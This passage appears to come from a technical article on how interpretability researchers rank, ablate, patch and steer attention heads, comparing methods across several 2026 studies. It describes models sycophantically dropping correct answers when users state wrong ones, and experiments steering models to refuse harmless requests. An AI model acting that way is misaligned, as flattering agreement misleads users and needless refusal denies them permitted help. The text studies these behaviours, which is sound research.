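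- "dog cat cat, hat sun sun, cup pen" follows ABB, so the answer is also "pen".

If a head carries the rule, patching it from the second prompt into the first should make the model apply ABB to "pen cup" and answer "cup". Neither prompt has "cup" as its answer, so a head that carried only the answer would not produce this change. Symbol abstraction heads also had to produce their effect at the last word of each example ("cat" and "sun"), which is the same in both prompts.

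Yang and colleagues found a fairly small number of heads that moved the logits in the predicted direction. This is a form of cross-prompt transfer, and it isolates the rule much better than a general rise in the source prompt's answer would. Their result isn't directly comparable to Quirke's, however, because they measured a shift in the logits, while Quirke also required the model's answer to change.

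They then ablated the heads in order of score, using 20 new prompts. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer instead of each chosen head. Ablating the top heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the right answer's probability close to zero, while the control did so only when they had ablated nearly all the model's heads.

This control shows that not just any head in those layers would have the same effect. But Yang and colleagues chose the control heads with the lowest scores, which makes this a weaker test than using random heads from the same layers. Random heads would show how much the top heads differ from typical ones.

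Yang and colleagues also checked where the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind attend and what they output. As predicted, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. The researchers then compared outputs across prompts in which the same word plays different roles and different words play the same role. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, and those of the retrieval heads when the word was the same. The first two kinds still carried some information about the particular word, so their symbols aren't fully abstract. These results are averages over the ten heads of each kind, so a few heads may not fit the description.

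In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) repeated some of these checks on small transformers they trained from scratch on a similar task. They found three symbol abstraction heads whose effects, attention and outputs were as expected. The other two kinds of head did not appear, and the models applied the rule through a gradual rotation of the residual stream. The first stage of the explanation therefore has support from more than one model, but the later stages may be specific to large pretrained models.

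They also showed that an intervention can distinguish two ways of solving the same task. They swapped the average residual-stream vectors for A and B at the third word of the example and counted how often the models switched to the other rule's answer. The models switched 98% of the time if any word could play either part in training, but almost never if each word always played the same part, which let the models memorise the parts. Both groups of models were nearly perfect on ordinary prompts, so accuracy alone would not have separated them.

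### From strings of letters to written reports

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether heads selected on artificial prompts also matter for ordinary language. Their main model was Pythia-410M. The artificial prompts contain long strings of the letters B and C in different proportions, and the researchers measured how the proportions affect the model's preference between two answer words. They searched for small sets of heads that both remove this effect when ablated and reproduce it when patched.

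In the language test, the model reads 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answers whether more of them support one state than the other. Each state word appears equally often whichever state has the majority, so the model can't succeed by counting words. Its accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Eight ablated heads | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
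|---|---|
| selected on the reports task | 15.2 |
| selected on strings of letters, with "yes" and "no" as answers | 8.2 |
| random, from the same layers | 0.8 |

The heads selected on strings of letters had about half the effect of heads selected on the task itself, and ten times the effect of random heads. In a separate, expanded experiment, heads selected this way lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. These figures have no confidence intervals across models, and the researchers selected the heads in only one run per model.

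Li and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer from Quirke's. They kept the same heads but did not move the heads' activations from the letter prompts to the reports. The result shows that the heads matter in both settings, but not that they carry the same content.

To learn how the heads work, Li and colleagues separately patched their attention weights and the vectors they write. A score of 1 means the patch fully reproduces the effect, and 0 means it doesn't help. For three of the four ways of ordering the letters, patching the vectors scored 0.85 to 0.92, but patching the attention weights scored only 0.12 to 0.35. For the fourth, the scores were 0.61 and 0.72 respectively. So in most cases, a map of where these heads attend would reveal little about their effect.

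The heads may be weighing evidence, or they may just help the model output "yes" or "no", which were the answers in both tasks. Li and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish the two, but their method and some of their other results point towards the second. Their search begins by ranking heads on how directly their outputs favour one answer word over the other. The heads had an effect at the last token but almost none at the positions of the letters. A set selected with one pair of answer words also had much weaker effects with some other pairs, such as "cat" and "dog".

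Xu's study gives another reason not to infer a head's role from attention alone. In Pythia 1B, the five heads that most resemble name movers attend strongly to the right name on the IOI task, yet ablating them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Xu concludes that they accompany the behaviour rather than cause it. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, so they may contribute to the answer when the S-inhibition heads are missing.

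### Checks for each kind of claim

| Claim | Checks it needs |
|---|---|
| The heads affect the behaviour | ablate before the output projection; use a graded score as well as accuracy; measure on held-out prompts |
| They matter more than other heads | compare with many random sets of the same size from the same layers |
| Their effect is specific to the behaviour | run the same ablation on other tasks the model can do; look for broken output |
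| They matter beyond the original prompts | keep the list fixed and test it on a new type of prompt |
| They carry a particular rule or operation | transfer their activations to a prompt that asks for something else, with same-computation and same-answer controls |
| They have no effect | confirm that the ablation changed the model; include a positive control |

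## Comparing head lists from different methods, and what steering shows

Controls like those in the previous section test one list of heads at a time. A researcher can also rank the heads by an unrelated method. If the same heads rank highest, the list is less likely to be an artefact of the method. Another common test is steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to push its output towards a chosen behaviour. When steering through the listed heads works, researchers often treat it as evidence that those heads produce the behaviour.

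### Heads that affect the answer and heads that represent the concept

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, ranked the heads of four models in two ways. Their prompts covered seven relations between words, such as antonyms, causes and effects, and singulars and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

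One ranking used the average indirect effect, the denoising score that Todd and colleagues introduced for function vectors, averaged over all three formats. The other ranking involved no intervention. Opiełka and colleagues measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then rank-correlated these similarities with a variable that is 1 if the two prompts show the same relation and 0 otherwise. For example, a head scores highly if it writes similar vectors for all antonym prompts, whatever their format.

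The table shows how many heads the two top-K lists shared. The last column is the average overlap between two random lists of 100 heads, which is K² divided by the total number of heads.

| Model | Heads in model | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | Chance at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
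| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top-five lists had no head in common in any model. Short random lists would hardly overlap either, so this result shows that the two rankings are close to unrelated at the top rather than opposed. The longer lists overlap three to seven times as much as random ones. The two kinds of head lie at similar depths, which might explain much of this overlap. If both lists were random draws from the same third of the layers, the expected overlap would triple.

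Opiełka and colleagues define a concept vector as the sum of the outputs of the top heads in the second ranking. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors were much more similar. The heads with the largest effects therefore carry substantial information about the prompt format as well as the relation.

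Patching within a single format may favour heads tied to that format. To check this, the researchers patched activations from one format into corrupted prompts in another, in all six combinations. The top five heads always included one to four of the original function-vector heads and never a top concept head. In two combinations, both with multiple-choice prompts as the target, the largest effect was only 0.01 or 0.02, so the evidence comes mainly from the other four.

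Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept heads don't appear to drive the model's behaviour on these tasks. But the average indirect effect is a denoising score, and denoising can miss heads that the behaviour depends on, such as the S-inhibition head L8H6 on the IOI task. Corrupting the concept heads in a clean run would test whether the behaviour depends on them too.

A steering experiment suggests that they could be. Its prompts mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations and ended with a word such as "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. Adding a concept vector for antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points if the vector came from English prompts, 54 if it came from French ones and 35 if it came from multiple-choice ones. The function vector from English prompts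 raised it by 56 points. But the function vector from French prompts promoted fragments of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket.

These figures are for a single word, but the same pattern generally held across relations. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a task the prompt has already introduced. A denoising test on shuffled examples can't detect this.

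### Comparing lists across training, prompts and methods

The overlap between two lists can also depend on when in training the researcher compares them. Opiełka and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yin and Steinhardt that induction heads can develop into function-vector heads during training. If so, a head could be on the induction list early in training and on the function-vector list later, without ever being on both.

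Some methods that involve no intervention agree better with causal rankings. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict each head's output from how much attention it pays, on average, from one kind of token to another. They rank heads by how far the actual output departs from the prediction. Heads that earlier studies linked to in-context learning cluster near the top. Function vectors built from this ranking transferred to new prompts about as accurately as those from causally selected heads, and the ranking needs only one forward pass. But Adler and colleagues build their vectors from the departures rather than the heads' whole outputs, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods select the same heads.

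A single method can give very stable lists when only the prompts change. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for heads that make a model abandon a right answer when the user states a wrong one. They ranked the heads in the first 17 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by patching, using multiple-choice science questions. Eight of the top ten heads were the same for free-form trivia questions, and eight were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". The first 17 layers contain 544 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average.

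### Ranking by ablation outcome

Chen and colleagues found these heads by patching, but used a different score to decide the order in which to ablate them. They used three versions of each question. The plain version contains no opinion, and the model answers it correctly. In the deceptive version, the user says something like "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model agrees. The third version swaps the letters of the right answer and a wrong one, so the correct letter changes without the user giving an opinion.

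Chen and colleagues patched each head's output at the last token from the plain run into the run with an opinion and the run with swapped letters. From layer 17 onwards, heads that mattered for the opinion tended to matter for the swapped letters too (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and some, which the paper calls opinion heads, mattered only when there was an opinion. A ranking based on the deceptive prompts alone would have mixed the two groups.

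Patching in the four opinion heads with the largest effects reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered sycophantically.

Patching replaces only what differs between the plain and deceptive runs. If an opinion head also does something useful on every question, the plain run supplies that too, and nothing is lost. Zero ablation removes the head's whole output, including the useful part. A head can therefore have a large patching effect and still be a bad one to ablate. Chen and colleagues ablated each opinion head separately and ranked the heads by

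accuracy on plain prompts + accuracy on deceptive prompts.

Suppose ablating head A raises deceptive accuracy from 0% to 40% and lowers plain accuracy from 100% to 98%, while ablating head B gives 45% and 85%. Ablating head B reduces sycophancy more, but the two accuracies sum to more for head A (138 against 130), so A ranks first. In Llama, the best single ablation raised deceptive accuracy by 44 percentage points, and none lowered plain accuracy by more than 6 points. Ablating a small set of heads in this order removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

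This ranking is useful for deciding which heads to switch off, but it combines how much a head contributes to sycophancy with how little the model's other abilities depend on that head. A head that carried most of the opinion signal could rank low because it was also essential for reading the question. The patching ranking is better for finding the heads that carry the opinion.

### Heads chosen by probe accuracy

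A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 steering method, trains a probe on every head and steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) compared this with its own method on maths questions.

For each head, they averaged its output over questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference as a "correctness direction". Both methods then steered eight heads along their own correctness directions. Only the choice of heads and the strength differed. COMPASS scores each head by

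s = (W_Uᵀ Δp) · δ,

where δ is the vector that steering adds to the residual stream through that head, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and Δp is the difference in how often each token begins a correct rather than an incorrect answer. A high score means that steering the head directly favours first tokens that tend to precede correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, on prompts that ask for an answer without working.

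| Model | Benchmark | No steering | Probe-chosen heads | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

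Steering the probe-chosen heads lowered accuracy in eight of the nine cases. A probe shows that a head's output differs between the two groups of questions, but not how amplifying that difference will affect the rest of the model.

However, the comparison also changes the layers, because heads selected with probes could come from anywhere in the model, while COMPASS selects only from a band of late layers (the last layer in Llama and the last two in Qwen3). A fairer test of the score is to steer random heads from the same band. On MATH-500, Llama scored 40.8% without steering in this experiment, 41.1% with eight random heads and 45.0% with the selected eight. So the choice of heads within a layer seems to matter, although the gain over no steering is only 21 questions out of 500.

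Dutta and colleagues seem to have found a good way to start the reasoning, which is a much narrower result than the paper's subtitle, "Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models", suggests. A last-layer head's output can affect only the model's prediction at the same position, so it can change the rest of the answer only through the token the model outputs. In one of the paper's examples, correct answers tend to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. Steering makes openings like "To" more likely, and the model then works through the problem in writing. On GSM8K, steering increased Qwen3-4B's average answer length from 68 tokens to 138. In Llama, the calculation that produces the right answer must happen mostly in the 31 unsteered layers, as the model processes the steps it has written. Forcing the first token to be "To", without steering any heads, would show how much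 of the gain comes from the opening alone.

### Generative Causal Mediation

Most head rankings measure the effect on a single token, which works badly for behaviours such as writing in verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score heads on whole responses instead. They start with pairs of prompts that differ very little, such as instructions to respond in prose or in verse, and save the model's response to each. They then run the original prompt, replace one head's output with its output from the contrasting prompt, and calculate

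IE = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response).

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so small effects add up. With responses of about 128 tokens, a head that makes each token of the verse response 2% more likely raises the response's log-probability by about 2.5. Early tokens probably still matter more, because once the context contains a few lines of verse, the model can continue the verse without the patched head's effect.

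The formula leaves out the baseline, which is harmless here because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues keep the sign and take the top k% of heads. They also rank heads by attribution patching and by a knockout score, which they compute by setting each head to zero.

They tested these rankings on three models: Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2 13B and SOLAR-10.7B. The three goals were to make the model refuse harmless requests, criticise a poem that the user says they love, and answer in verse. For each ranking they tried three ways of steering:

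- Difference-in-means steering adds the average difference between a head's outputs on the two kinds of prompt.
- Mean steering replaces the head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts.
- ReFT trains an adjustment on examples of the desired response.

They combined 12 values of k, from 1% to 100%, with ten steering strengths. Another language model judged the responses, and a response counted as a success only if it got top marks for relevance, fluency and showing the intended behaviour. The scores below are average success rates over all 120 combinations.

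| Model, goal and steering method | Activation patching | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal, difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SOLAR, verse, difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| OLMo, refusal, difference-in-means | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Qwen, criticism, mean steering | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, verse, mean steering | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SOLAR, verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
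| Average of all 27 cases | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Activation patching beat probes in 18 of the 27 cases, lost in six and tied in three. Both activation patching and attribution patching averaged 0.40. Probe-chosen heads did better than random heads on average, so probes aren't always as poor a guide as they were for COMPASS. The knockout ranking averaged 0.26, about the same as choosing at random, so the heads whose removal matters most were evidently not the best to steer. Chen and colleagues had the reverse problem. In both studies, the most useful ranking was the one closest to the intervention the researchers planned to make.

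Averaging over all the settings favours a ranking that works across many of them, even if another does better at its best setting. For verse in Qwen with mean steering, attribution patching averaged 0.18 but reached 0.98 with 7% of the heads and a strength of 9. The averages also include the ten settings where k is 100% and every ranking selects the same heads, so the rankings look slightly more alike than they are.

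The paper reports p < 0.001 for the advantage of both patching methods over probes and random heads. That probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats 3,240 settings as independent pairs, though many are neighbouring points on the same grid and share a model and prompts. The advantage also depended on the steering method. At least one of the three causal rankings significantly beat the baseline in 94% of comparisons with difference-in-means steering, but only 44% with ReFT. ReFT trains its adjustment, which may make up for a poor choice of heads.

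Other results in the paper count against the idea that successful steering identifies special heads. Steering a random 3% of heads was enough to make the model criticise the poem every time. Steering every head at once, without amplification, often worked about as well as steering a selected set, although it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. Steering every head also did little harm to scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, while steering the heads chosen by the rankings that found the smallest effective sets tended to do the most harm.

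The main scores were measured on the same prompts used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On new datasets, success rates fell to 10–30% for criticism, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

### The debate over localisation and editing

A similar question came up earlier about editing facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used activation patching to locate where GPT models store facts, then changed them by editing the weights there. The successful edits seemed to confirm the locations, but in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that causal localisation did not predict where editing would work.

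One possible explanation is the dormant routes described earlier. Another is that patching restores an activation the model computed itself, while editing writes something new. A layer that merely receives a fact could be as easy to overwrite as the layer that retrieved it. If so, Hase and colleagues' result is evidence against using patching to choose where to edit, but it doesn't show whether patching correctly identifies what the model uses.

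Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their results as stronger than Hase and colleagues', because steering all the heads could make localisation unnecessary. Yet their table shows that a causal ranking can help predict where steering will work, at least when the researcher steers only a few heads. The two papers' findings are compatible, because patching activations has much less in common with editing weights than with steering. The ranking swaps in a head's output from the contrasting prompt, and mean steering swaps in a scaled average of the same outputs, so it is unsurprising that one helps predict the other.

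Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect localisation to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but leave this to future work. Each of their three goals involves a single switch between two kinds of response, which may be unusually easy to make by steering at many different places in the model.

### What successful steering shows

Suppose a researcher steers head 3 of a layer by adding a vector δ to what it writes to the residual stream. The layer adds all its heads' outputs to that stream, so adding δ through head 7, or directly to the stream, would have exactly the same effect on the model's output. The choice of head matters only because the researcher calculates δ from that head's activations. Difference-in-means steering and COMPASS both work this way, so their success shows that later parts of the model respond to the vector, but not that the head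 normally supplies enough of it to determine the answer. Mean steering differs slightly because it also removes the head's original output.

The more strongly a head is steered, the more its effect can differ from what it normally does. Dutta and colleagues measure strength in standard deviations of a head's normal activity along the correctness direction, and they chose about 16 for Llama and 26 for Qwen3. An ordinary prompt is unlikely to produce anything close to that. Strong steering can therefore succeed through a head that plays no part in the normal behaviour, like head D in the earlier yes-or-no model.

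Successful steering with selected heads is better evidence about location when steering other heads rarely works. For verse in SOLAR, with difference-in-means steering, the gap between patching-chosen and random heads (0.46 against 0.13) shows that the ranking found heads with something most others lack. For criticism of the poem, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, so success with selected heads is almost no evidence about location. As with ablation, the comparison heads should come from the same layers. They should also receive vectors of the same size.

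Failed steering can also mislead, because the fault may lie in the steering method rather than the heads. For example, with ReFT, SOLAR's average success rate for verse was 0.00 under all five ways of choosing heads, including random choice, but the heads chosen by activation patching reached 0.46 with difference-in-means steering.

To find where a model produces an answer, a researcher has to measure what the heads contribute at their normal strength. Chen and colleagues measured this by taking a head's output from one trivia question, where the user had stated a wrong answer, and patching it into an unrelated question. The late answer-retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer substantially more likely, so they carry the answer itself. The opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a reference to the user's preferred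 answer, which later heads use to look up the answer. Ablating the opinion heads is effective at stopping the sycophantic answer, even though the model retrieves that answer several layers later.
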